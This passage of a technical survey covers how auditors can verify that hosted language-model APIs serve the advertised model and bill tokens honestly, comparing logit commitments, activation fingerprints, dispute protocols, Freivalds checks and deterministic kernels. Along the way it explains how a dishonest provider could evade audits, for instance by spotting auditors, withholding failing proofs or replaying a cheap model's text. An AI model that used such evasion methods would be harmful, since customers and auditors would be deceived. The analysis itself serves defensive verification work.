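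The available evidence suggests that some resellers cheat a great deal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. The researchers caution that passing such a test supports a model's identity but does not prove it. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers tested. A large model owner with a reputation to protect might cheat much less often, if at all.

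Text-based tests can detect some substitution near the 10% floor with far fewer requests. Using 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. For the main Qwen substitute, with fixed sampling settings, the detection rate was 73% at 25% substitution, 33% at 10% and 9% at 5%. The highest false-alarm rate among 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%, which is acceptable for screening but much too high to justify a penalty. The test also requires the model's weights and accepts FP8 as honest. An auditor of open models could use it to decide which providers should get more of the resource-intensive audits.

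Whether a provider would cheat on fewer than 10% of requests depends on the penalty. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives a simple condition for a provider that has put down a deposit: the probability of an audit times the amount the provider would lose must be at least as large as the saving from cheating. The model treats every audit as certain to reveal cheating. Lim and Yong include the detection probability, which gives

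a·p·F > g

where a is the probability of an audit, p the probability that the audit detects the cheating, F the penalty and g the gain from one dishonest answer. With one audit per 100,000 requests and a detection rate of 1%, F has to be more than ten million times g. If cheating saves a tenth of a cent per answer, the penalty for each flagged answer has to exceed $10,000.

Guo and colleagues do not specify a penalty, and under their daily rule a single flag has no consequences. Suppose a service handles 300 million requests a day and saves a tenth of a cent on each dishonest answer. Cheating on 10% of requests saves $30,000 a day, and the auditor catches it on 35% of days, so a penalty of about $85,000 would make it unprofitable on average. Cheating on 1% saves only $3,000 a day, but the auditor catches it so rarely that the penalty would have to be about $11 million. Accumulating evidence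 with the monthly count of ten flags lowers the penalty needed to deter this less frequent cheating to about $220,000.

Losing business can also penalize a provider, but only one that plans to keep operating under the same name. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified. Four of the services had closed by the time they wrote up the study.

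### Auditors who look like customers

A provider could recognise an auditor by its prompts, its account or its pattern of use. Cai and colleagues note that a provider might swap in another model less often when repeated prompts or known benchmark questions suggest an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends realistic prompts and sends each one once.

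The statistics also depend on the auditor sending prompts like those customers send, because Guo and colleagues define the cheating share over random prompts. Their experiments used school mathematics and short factual questions. An auditor who sent only these would learn little about cheating on long documents or coding sessions, where a provider has more computation to save.

Accounts are harder to disguise. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the auditor reveals itself immediately after receiving each answer, 3,000 times a day. The provider then knows which account sent the request, so the auditor would need a steady supply of new accounts that do not look related. Guo and colleagues do not explain how the auditor would get them.

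Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by having each computer sometimes generate answers and sometimes check them. The messages have the same format in both cases, so the computer's operator cannot tell which job it is doing. This works in a network that distributes tasks among many interchangeable computers, but not for a company that sells its own model to the public.

For a commercial service, an auditor could randomly select from answers that customers have already received, so the sample would consist of real customer traffic. The server already returns a commitment with every answer and keeps the records in case the user asks for an audit. Customers would have to show the auditor their prompts and answers, which many businesses would refuse to do. The number of audits would also need a limit, because anyone who could request them freely could burden the provider with hundreds of times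 the work of an ordinary request.

### Inflated token counts

Overbilling can involve large sums. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) cites a single benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one.

Guo and colleagues state in Proposition 4.4 that overreporting tokens is a special case of model substitution. Their proof takes a model that makes N decisions and reports N tokens, then constructs a second model that makes the same N decisions followed by K dummy decisions, which leave the hidden state unchanged. The second model outputs the text from the first N decisions but reports N + K tokens, so the customer receives the same text and a larger bill. Since this padded model differs from the committed one, a provider that overbills has in effect substituted a model.

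This works as a formal equivalence, at least for dense models, in which every decision is a token. But it does not show that the LDD would reveal overbilling. Proposition 4.2 links substitution to large distances when a provider uses different weights, whereas the padded model uses the committed weights and changes only the functions around them. The detection rates for the smaller Llama and Qwen models therefore do not apply to overbilling. Guo and colleagues did not test overbilling experimentally because they considered the proof sufficient.

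The exact check in the protected program offers stronger protection. It recalculates the token count from the recorded decisions, and should catch a false count in nearly every audited answer if the commitment or the attested program fixes the output function. If it caught every false count, the auditor would need only 29 audits to catch a provider that overbills on 10% of requests, and 299 for one that overbills on 1%. An experiment would still help confirm that an implementation counts hidden and visible tokens correctly.

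The check does not show whether the tokens were necessary. An owner could commit to a model or a hidden prompt that produces needlessly long reasoning, and every billed token would still be genuine. A provider that chooses its own random seeds also has some influence over how long an answer is.

Other methods are designed to check hidden tokens without rerunning the model. In CoIn, the provider converts each hidden token and the block of text around it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and commits to them in a Merkle tree. The auditor opens some of the blocks and uses small neural networks to check whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases with three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. The network that compares blocks with answers also misclassified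 about 12% of genuine samples. If the audit fails, the user may ask the provider to disclose the original reasoning, which the provider wanted to keep secret.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer, which requires no cooperation from the provider. The paper argues that hashes offer little assurance when the provider controls the entire execution. This is a fair objection to a commitment alone, but an audit proof answers much of it by comparing the committed data with the reference model. An estimate can reveal large overcharges but can't settle a small dispute, because reasoning length varies too much between similar questions.

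A provider can report a false token count even for visible text. Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might write "Morocco" as one token, while the provider bills for three: "Mor", "oc" and "co". Their sequential test compares the reported count with the average length of the token sequences the model would use for the same text. It detected the dishonest billing policies they tried within about 70 answers, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The test needs the model's next-token probabilities. Guo and colleagues' protected program would detect the same trick in a single audited answer because it has the model's actual token choices.

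A bill can be wrong even when the count for each answer is correct. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, consider AI agents that make many calls through a broker. The broker could count a genuine receipt twice or attribute it to the wrong task. Their system, TokenProv, uses signed receipts from the provider to check which calls a bill covers. The provider can commit to the evidence in the receipt before settlement and produce a proof only if someone asks for an audit. With signed receipts, the service ran at 94% to 107% of its normal throughput, and each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of additional processing.

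### Refusals and missing proofs

When a provider overbills, the token count is wrong, so the protected program stops and the provider has no valid proof to send. The auditor therefore never sees a suspicious distribution. Guo and colleagues' pseudocode does not treat an invalid or missing proof as a failure. Read literally, the procedure would not reject a provider for overbilling, which they consider the most serious fraud.

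One remedy is to count every missing proof as a flag, but this could be unfair to honest providers. Suppose one audit in 1,000 fails because a machine crashes or a connection drops. With 3,000 audits a day, an honest provider would average three missing proofs a day and exceed the limit on 35% of days, as often as the 10% cheater.

The auditor can solve most of this by letting the provider retry with the same records. The commitment has already fixed the logits, so a retry doesn't let the provider change what it has to prove. Only proofs still missing after a deadline would count against the provider. The deadline has to allow for slow proofs, since one audit can take hours in the prototype.

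Any remaining allowance for missing proofs has to be very small. A provider can compute the LDD before it responds and withhold any proof that would be flagged. A 10% cheater can expect only three flags among 3,000 audits, so an allowance of ten missing proofs a day could hide all of them. Lim and Yong treat a refusal as an outcome separate from acceptance and leave the penalty to whoever runs the service. Publishing the numbers of missing proofs and failed audits would at least let customers see a pattern.

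### Whether false logits could help a provider

The calculations so far assume that a dishonest provider commits to the logits its less compute-intensive model actually used. It could instead commit to made-up logits that look better. In Proposition F.1, Guo and colleagues state that a rational provider gains nothing from this. They assume that the provider has a fixed computing budget and always uses the best approximation of the advertised model that fits within it.

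The proof is by contradiction. Of all the procedures the provider could run within its budget, let M be the one whose logits are closest to the reference logits. If the provider could fabricate even closer logits, it would have to compute them within the same budget. The fabrication method would then be one of those procedures, so M would not be the closest.

This correctly shows that a provider cannot commit to better logits than its budget allows it to compute. However, "closest" refers to a single measure of distance, whereas the auditor counts the steps above a threshold. Take two procedures for a 100-step answer:

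| Procedure | TV distances | Average | Steps above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 at every step | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 at 90 steps, 0.15 at 10 steps | 0.024 | 10 |

Procedure B is closer on average, but A is more likely to pass, so a provider that wanted to pass might not choose the closest approximation. Guo and colleagues could fix this part by using the auditor's statistic as the distance. The proposition would then be that the provider commits to the logits most likely to pass, which would give an auditor little reassurance.

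The assumption about the budget is also doubtful. A provider that wants to maximise profit has no reason to spend a fixed amount on the best possible approximation. It would look for the cheapest way to keep its customers and stay within the auditor's limits. Guo and colleagues themselves say elsewhere that the provider may deviate to reduce computing costs or increase billing.

Finally, the proof does not connect the committed logits to the ones that produced the text. The set of available procedures includes any calculation that outputs logits, even if the server did not use it to choose tokens. Replaying the draw in the protected program is a better safeguard, because false logits would have to produce exactly the returned tokens and also be close to the reference. This makes fabrication considerably harder, but only if the record contains the logit values.

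Lim and Yong write that a practical model of the cost of cheating needs end-to-end attacks as well as detection probabilities. Guo and colleagues tested only servers that commit to the logits they used, so the experiments don't show how detection rates would change against a provider that adapts to the audit.

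## Committing to intermediate activations instead of logits

A server can record the activations passed between layers instead of the logits, which are the last values a network computes before it picks a token. Activations provide more evidence per token, because switching to a cheaper model changes thousands of them even when the chosen token stays the same. They also take far more space. Llama-3-70B passes 8,192 numbers per token from one layer to the next, or 16 KB in BF16. Recording them after each of its 80 layers would take about 1.3 GB for a 1,000-token answer, compared with 80 to 120 KB for the compact logit record. Practical schemes therefore compress the activations, or commit to them and open only a few.

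Most of these schemes also need an auditor who holds the weights and can work out what the activations should have been. The owner of a closed model cannot safely share activations for comparison, because anyone who collected the inputs and outputs of one weight matrix for 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens could solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding. Guo and colleagues' protected program could compare activations in secret, but the server would have to store and hash much more data for every answer.

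### Two compact fingerprints

*TopLoc*, a paper by researchers at the company Prime Intellect, describes a scheme of the same name that keeps only the 128 largest activations of the last hidden layer for every 32 new tokens. Rounding differences between honest runs affect large activations least. A small activation often results from two large numbers that nearly cancel, so a tiny change in either can alter it completely. In a test with 2,000 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the generating run and the checking run agreed on the exponent, or scale, of 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 activations.

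Storing each activation as a four-byte position and a two-byte value would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC needs 258 because it stores a polynomial instead. Suppose the two largest activations are at positions 3 and 7 and have the values 5 and 9. The line P(x) = x + 2 passes through both points, so the server sends only its two coefficients, 1 and 2. The checker runs the model over the finished text, finds the largest activations, and compares their values with P at their positions. At positions 3 and 7, P gives the server's values. If the checker's list contains position 4 instead, P gives 6, a meaningless value that will usually fail the comparison.

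With 128 activations, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The server calculates them with integer arithmetic to avoid rounding. Two more bytes store a number the checker uses to convert positions. The record takes about 8 bytes per token.

For BF16, the checker rejects the record if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also compares the fractions where the exponents agree, and rejects the record if they differ by more than 10 units on average or 8 at the median. Honest runs stayed well within these limits on different Nvidia cards and with three attention implementations. At worst, 28 exponents differed, and the fractions differed by 6.3 units on average and 4 at the median. The checker also rejected every run that used a different model or a secretly altered prompt, including a prompt that told the model to always praise tacos.

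FP8 is much harder to detect. *TopLoc* reports only a small margin between FP8 and BF16, and suggests that a checker may need the same hardware and attention code as the provider to tell them apart reliably. It also notes that a customer could search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors and use them to make an honest provider fail the check. This risk matters most where a provider loses its deposit after a failed check.

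Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations differently in a method called Activation-DiFR. The server and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has k rows and D columns. D is the number of activations per token, such as 4,096, and k is much smaller, such as 8. If a is the server's list of activations and â the checker's, they compute

f = P·a

f̂ = P·â

d = ‖f − f̂‖₂

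where ‖ ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. The server sends only f. Each of its k numbers mixes all 4,096 activations, so a deviation in any of them affects it. The rows of P have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so on average the squared distance shrinks by a factor of k/D, here 1/512. Honest and dishonest deviations shrink by about the same factor, which keeps them distinguishable. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in mathematics, guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances in this sense.

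At two bytes per number, a fingerprint with k = 8 takes 16 bytes. The server can lower the average per token by recording fingerprints for only some tokens. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly with two tokens, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR, which uses only the text. On the noisier Qwen3-30B-A3B, this took about four. Detecting FP8 cache rounding took about four tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

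The next table shows how many bytes per token each method needed to detect FP8 cache rounding with a score of 0.999 out of 1, at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Model | Server's card | Checker's card | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | H200 | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Checking Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different GPU took about 26 times as much data with Activation-DiFR and 57 times as much with TOPLOC. Activations give a stronger signal than tokens, but harmless differences between machines affect them too.

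Other schemes record different information about intermediate activations. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. The server builds a Merkle tree over a summary of these features at one published layer, and the checker opens random positions. In Wang and colleagues' VeriLLM, the computers in the network hold the same model and check one another's hidden states.

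### Whether the model wrote the text

Fingerprints have the same weakness as a record of twenty token numbers per step. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the advertised model over the finished text to produce a perfect record. Karvonen and colleagues object that the record shows only that the text and the activations are consistent, not that the model's sampling produced the text. *TopLoc* lists this as a limitation of its scheme.

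Karvonen and colleagues consider the economic threat small, because the provider still has to run the correct model and so pays the costs it wanted to avoid. But a model can process existing text in a parallel pass three to five times as fast as it can generate it. If the small model needs a tenth of the large model's computing time, the provider would still save 57% to 70% of that time.

Committing to logits alone does not solve this. The network computes the logits from the last hidden state with little more than one matrix multiplication, so the provider could take them from the same parallel pass. Replaying the sampling from the stored logits helps if the provider cannot choose the seed. The small model's text would then fail the check at the first token where the two models disagree.

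The provider could correct that token, let the small model continue, and repeat until the whole text passed. But every token would then match the advertised model's output, so the customer would receive the text they paid for. This is close to speculative decoding, a legitimate technique in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them in parallel.

An auditor who checks activations can also repeat the token sampling, which is why Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR for critical uses. But that auditor has to use its own logits, which differ slightly from the server's, so some honestly generated tokens will not match. With committed logits, the auditor can replay the sampling exactly and then separately test how far those logits are from the reference. The two-commitment scheme therefore resolves the objection, but only if it stores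 logit values and does not let the provider choose the seed.

### TAO's limits for each operation

A fingerprint can show that a run deviated but not which calculation went wrong. Yao and colleagues' TAO sets a separate error limit for every operator (a basic operation such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax). Worst-case rounding errors grow so much from layer to layer that a limit derived for the whole network would be useless, but a single operation with known inputs has a fairly small error.

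One kind of limit comes from the theory of rounding. Let u be the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. Suppose a program adds up n numbers x₁, …, x_n one after another. If s is the true sum and ŝ the computed one, then

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_{n−1} · Σ|x_i|

γ_k = k·u / (1 − k·u)

The formula allows for all n − 1 additions rounding in the most harmful direction. With 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. If their absolute values add up to 100, the computed sum could be off by up to 0.024.

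Rounding errors rarely all have the same sign. If they are independent and average zero, their total grows only with the square root of the number of additions. Under these assumptions, Yao and colleagues replace γ_k with about 4u√k, a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. In the example, this lowers the limit from 0.024 to 0.0015.

The program handles more complicated operators in short steps. A softmax, for example, subtracts the largest input from every input, takes exponentials, and divides each one by their sum. At each step, the program calculates how much of the earlier error carries over and adds the new rounding error. Similar templates cover about 35 other common operators. The error limits are still loose because the formula adds absolute values, whereas real inputs have mixed signs and many errors cancel.

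The formula also requires k·u to be less than 1. In BF16, u is 1/256, so the formula fails for sums of more than 256 numbers unless the chip keeps the running sum in FP32. Even then, rounding the result to BF16 adds a much larger error, so TAO's FP32 limits would have to be much looser for an ordinary BF16 service.

The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues derive it as follows:

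1. Run the same 50 inputs on four types of Nvidia card.
2. For every operator and every pair of cards, compute the absolute and relative difference between each pair of output values.
3. Summarise the differences as percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. This makes inputs of different lengths comparable.
4. For each percentile, take the highest value from any input and any pair of cards, and multiply it by three.

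Percentiles are harder to exploit than a single maximum. Suppose the largest honest difference for an operator is 0.00002 and the 95th percentile is 0.000003. Tripling these values gives thresholds of 0.00006 and 0.000009. A provider that shifts a tenth of the values by 0.00001 stays far below the threshold for the maximum but exceeds the one for the 95th percentile.

The measured thresholds for language models are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones because the measured errors are far below the theoretical limits. For Qwen3-8B, most measured errors are between one millionth and one hundred-thousandth, while most theoretical limits are between one thousandth and one hundredth. The gap is much smaller for ResNet-152, an image classifier, where both are around one hundred-thousandth.

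None of Yao and colleagues' attempts to change a model's answer succeeded under the measured thresholds. On Qwen3-8B, these attempts moved the logits at most 11% of the way to a different token on average. Under the square-root version of the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Under the worst-case version, up to 12.6% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large, an older text model.

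There were no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 330. This bound applies only to the four types of card used to set the thresholds. Yao and colleagues expect that new cards or software could trigger disputes against honest providers until someone measures the new setup and updates the thresholds.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

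A TAO server does not commit to its activations for every answer. It posts only one hash for the run, and reveals more if someone objects:

1. The provider puts down a deposit and posts the hash. If nobody challenges the answer before a deadline, the answer becomes final.
2. A challenger reruns the model. If its output differs from the provider's by more than the thresholds allow, it puts down its own deposit and opens a dispute.
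3. The provider divides the model's operators, in the order they run, into N parts. It commits to the values that enter and leave each part.
4. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first one whose outputs exceed the thresholds. By naming it, the challenger accepts all the earlier parts, so both sides agree on the inputs to this one.
5. They repeat the last two steps within that part until a single operator remains.
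6. If the provider's result is outside the theoretical limit for that operator, the provider loses. If it is inside, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the result meets the tighter measured thresholds.

The loser forfeits its deposit. A dispute over a model with 1,000 operators takes ten rounds if N is 2 and four if N is 8. For Qwen3-8B with N = 2, a dispute took 13 steps, and the challenger did between 46% and 100% of the computation in one full run of the model. The committee members can use much weaker machines because they run only one operator, but a majority of them must be honest.

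The provider has to reproduce its activations when a dispute begins. This is presumably why Yao and colleagues use software settings that make repeated runs on the same machine match. The settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

A dispute is much better than random sampling at finding a single false step, which Lim and Yong's sampled proofs would usually miss. In TAO, the challenger traces the discrepancy to the operator where it starts, even if the provider ran every other operator correctly.

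This works only if somebody reruns the answer. TAO pays successful challengers out of the provider's forfeited deposit and also orders random audits, which customers fund through fees. To deter a cheap substitute, the penalty has to exceed

(C − C′) / (d − ε)

where C is the cost of running the right model, C′ the cost of the substitute, d the chance of catching a cheater, and ε the chance of penalising an honest provider. If 5% of answers get a check and nearly every check works, the penalty has to be about 20 times the saving. The multiples in Guo and colleagues' scheme are far higher because its audits are so rare. TAO can check more often because anyone with the public weights can simply rerun the model, whereas a closed model requires a slow proof.

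For generated text, the two sides would first look for the earliest disputed token, then for the disputed operator within that step. Two honest runs can pick different tokens when the candidates are nearly tied, so Yao and colleagues propose committing in advance to a rule for choosing between them, such as alphabetical order.

Such a rule only moves the problem to the threshold. If tokens count as tied when their logits are within 0.03 of each other, one honest run might produce a gap of 0.0299 and apply the rule, while another produces 0.0301 and does not. Guo and colleagues' forced decisions are more robust because the checking run follows the recorded token whether or not the logits were nearly tied.

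### Opening a few values from a committed trace

An auditor can also check parts of a run without rerunning the model at all. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* introduced a test that follows a random path through the network. The owner commits to the weights in advance, and for each answer the server commits to the trace, the list of all activations, in a Merkle tree. Each activation a_j depends on the activations that feed into it:

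a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij · a_i)

where w_ij are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The auditor picks a random output value, and the server opens that value, the activations that feed into it and the weights between them. The auditor checks the equation, picks one of those activations at random, and repeats the check one layer further back. This continues until the path reaches the input, which the auditor already knows.

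The check uses the server's own recorded inputs at every step, so it only has to tolerate rounding error from one operation at a time. A path is also more informative than a few random activations, because related models differ mainly in their later layers and every path passes through those layers. For example, the weights of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differ by about 5% on average, and their activations typically differed by about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last.

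Committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4, whereas zkLLM needs more than six minutes to prove a run of the same model. The opened data came to about 3.4 MB, and roughly half of it consisted of weights and their Merkle hashes. Because the auditor receives these weights, it doesn't need a copy of the model. But several thousand audits could expose much of the model, so an owner who wants to keep the weights secret could not use the test in this form.

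The faster check gives a much weaker guarantee. If a provider tampers with one activation in a layer of N, a random path has only a 1/N chance of passing through it. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. The test works against a provider that honestly records a different model's run, and the researchers' attempts to forge a passing trace all failed. They leave open whether the test can protect language models against arbitrary forged traces.

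*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) commits to the hidden state after every block of the network. It uses a polynomial commitment with several variables, which takes much less time to compute than one with a single variable. Fitting a polynomial to 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with two. The auditor chooses some blocks, the server opens values from them, and the auditor recomputes those values from the public weights and checks that they match within a tolerance. The auditor doesn't need a graphics card. Like Lim and Yong's commitment, the scheme needs a trusted setup.

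The scheme concentrates on the blocks where tampering would change the output most, which it identifies from statistics of the weights. A provider that knew this rule could cheat in the other blocks, so the auditor sometimes ignores the rule and chooses blocks at random. If the auditor selects a block with probability p and then checks k random values from it, and a share ρ of that block's values is wrong, the chance of catching the provider is at least

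p · [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

With p = 0.25, k = 20 and a tenth of the values wrong, this is 22%. If only one value in 4,096 is wrong, it falls to about 0.12%. A provider that runs a different model throughout would produce many errors, but a careful forger could limit the errors to a few values, much as in the random-path test.

Baser and colleagues measured an overhead of 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, for a LLaMA2-13B answer that took 10.2 seconds to generate. Verification took 12 milliseconds. On three newer models, including Qwen3-14B and Gemma4-12B, the overhead was between 0.39% and 0.93%. The method detected 96% of their attacks on LLaMA2-13B, while TOPLOC detected 83%. The difference was largest for altered prompts, some of which barely changed the final activations that TOPLOC records. Baser and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, so the ranking could be different for the substitutions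 that providers actually make.

### CommitLLM and Freivalds' check

Argentina's Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass developed CommitLLM, a scheme for open-weight models. The server keeps a trace of each run on its normal graphics cards, and the customer can check an answer on an ordinary processor. For Llama-3.1-70B, a routine audit takes 1.3 milliseconds per token.

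Most of a model's arithmetic is large matrix products. CommitLLM tests a claimed product Y = WX with Freivalds' check, which compares vY with (vW)X for a random row vector v. The checker needs the weights W, but it can calculate vW once for each matrix and reuse it for every answer. For a matrix in Llama-3.1-70B with 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, multiplying by one token's activations takes about 235 million multiplications, while the check takes fewer than 37,000 once vW is known.

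The provider must never learn v. If it knew that v was (2, 3), it could add 3 to the first entry of Y and subtract 2 from the second. The errors would cancel in vY, and the false result would pass the check.

The check can be exact only if the arithmetic is. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems gives results for three models, all with 8-bit weights and activations. Even 28,672 products of 8-bit integers add up to less than 500 million, well within the range of a 32-bit integer, so the sum involves no rounding and the order of additions doesn't matter. In BF16, even honestly computed matrix products would contain rounding errors, so the checker would have to allow a tolerance again. Lim and Yong's software includes integer and floating-point versions of Freivalds' check, but only as diagnostics not yet connected to their commitments.

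Freivalds' check does not cover operations such as softmax, normalization and token selection, so an audit has to test these separately. CommitLLM's main drawback is that recording the trace adds 12% to 14% to the work of serving every answer, including those that nobody audits, whereas Guo and colleagues' logit record reduced throughput by 1% or less. CommitLLM therefore best suits customers who want to check many of their own answers. A provider that expects very few audits would do better to record little and accept a slow proof.

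### The schemes side by side

The last column of the table lists the main gap that remains in each scheme even if everyone follows the procedure.

| Scheme | What the server commits to | Who needs the weights | Server cost | What is left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' two commitments | Logits or top-20 lists, and expert choices | Only the protected program | 0.3–1.0% of throughput | The random draw, if the record has no logit values |
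| TOPLOC | The 128 largest final activations per 32 tokens | The auditor | 8 bytes per token | Whether the model's sampling produced the text |
| Activation-DiFR | A random projection of the activations | The auditor | From under 1 to 30 bytes per token | Whether the model's sampling produced the text |
| TAO | Input and output, with activations only in a dispute | The challenger | 0.3% more time per answer | Answers that nobody reruns |
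| Random-path test | Every activation | Nobody, but the auditor sees the opened weights | 5.8 ms per run of Llama-2-7B | Tampering with a few activations |
| TensorCommitments | The hidden state after every block | The auditor, but without a graphics card | Under 1% more time per answer | Values outside the sample |
| CommitLLM | A trace of the run | The auditor, to prepare the checks | 12–14% more work per answer | Answers that nobody audits |

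## Making execution bitwise reproducible

Most of the schemes so far allow for differences between honest runs, so they need a limit on how large those differences can be. The alternative is to make every run of the same request produce the same bits. The server commits to a hash of its logits, the auditor reruns the request and hashes the resulting logits, and any difference between the two hashes counts as a breach.

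Bitwise reproducibility would greatly simplify Guo and colleagues' scheme. The auditor would no longer need an LDD or thresholds. The provider could delete the recorded logits, because it could recreate them from the prompt, the seed and the weights. Rounding to FP8 would change the logits of practically every answer, so the auditor would need 29 audits for a 95% chance of catching a provider that did it on 10% of requests. Under the LDD rule, the same chance typically takes 600 to 3,000 audits.

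The hash has to cover the logits as well as the text, because a short answer can match the honest text even when the server ran the model differently. Karvonen and colleagues measured 96% agreement, token by token, for a server with an FP8 cache. If the mismatches were independent, about two thirds of that server's ten-token answers would match the honest text in full.

Ordinary serving software is not exact enough for such a check, even on matching hardware.

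### Why the batch size changes the order of additions

Some GPU programs add up results in the unpredictable order in which thousands of parallel threads finish, but a language model normally uses none of these programs to generate text. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He therefore rejects the common explanation that this ordering makes a model's output vary between runs. In a simple test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

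The batch is what varies, and it affects the sums as follows:

1. The server processes all waiting requests together, so the batch size changes with the load.
2. With a large batch, there is enough work to give every core of the chip its own sums. Each core adds up all the products for an output value by itself.
3. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do. The software therefore splits each sum across several cores and adds their partial results at the end.
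4. Because floating-point addition depends on the order, the two methods can round to different results.

For example, if one core adds 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BF16, it gets 256, but if two cores add two numbers each, they get 256 and 2, which add up to 258. Thinking Machines Lab computed one row of a matrix product alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by up to 1,669, in an extreme case where partial sums of around a billion mostly cancelled.

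A server that received the same set of requests again would give exactly the same answers. But each customer controls only one request in the batch, so the server looks random to them.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Most operations in a model treat each number separately and need no change. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three that involve sums:

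- Normalization adds up the squares of a token's activations. The new kernel always keeps this sum on one core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.
- Matrix multiplication divides its output into tiles. The new kernel uses one tile size and one type of chip instruction for all batch sizes, since different instructions can add in different orders internally. It is about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library.
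- Attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text. A long sum on a single core would be too slow, and the kernel has to split it.

Attention kernels usually choose how many pieces to split a sum into based on how many cores are free. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the same sum always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

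Cached text can also break reproducibility by changing the order of additions. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If the kernel processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. Writing the new values into the cache first and then processing everything together keeps the order the same.

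Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers with ordinary kernels. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common 1,000-token answer appeared 78 times. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

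The first batch-invariant version of vLLM took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang team built on this work later the same month. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode too.

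These kernels remove only one source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number of GPUs and the GPU version can also change a model's answers. Thinking Machines Lab promises identical results only for the same hardware and software version.

### Checking a fast run afterwards

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced Llama-3.1-8B's throughput by 24% to 36% when the server worked through a fixed set of requests. The mode slows down every request in a batch, even if only one customer wants a reproducible answer. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but this fell to 415 when one of them needed determinism.

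Their own system, LLM-42, keeps the fast kernels and corrects the results. It relies on two observations. Rounding rarely changes the next token as long as the text so far is the same, and most kernels use a fixed order of additions for inputs of a fixed size. For a request that needs determinism, the server does the following:

1. It processes the prompt without arbitrarily mixing in other customers' prompts. This gives a reproducible first token.
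2. It generates the next tokens with the ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is convenient, and holds them back from the customer.
3. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 32 or 64, it runs them through the same model again in one parallel pass. This pass always has the same size, and the server fills any empty places with dummy tokens.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
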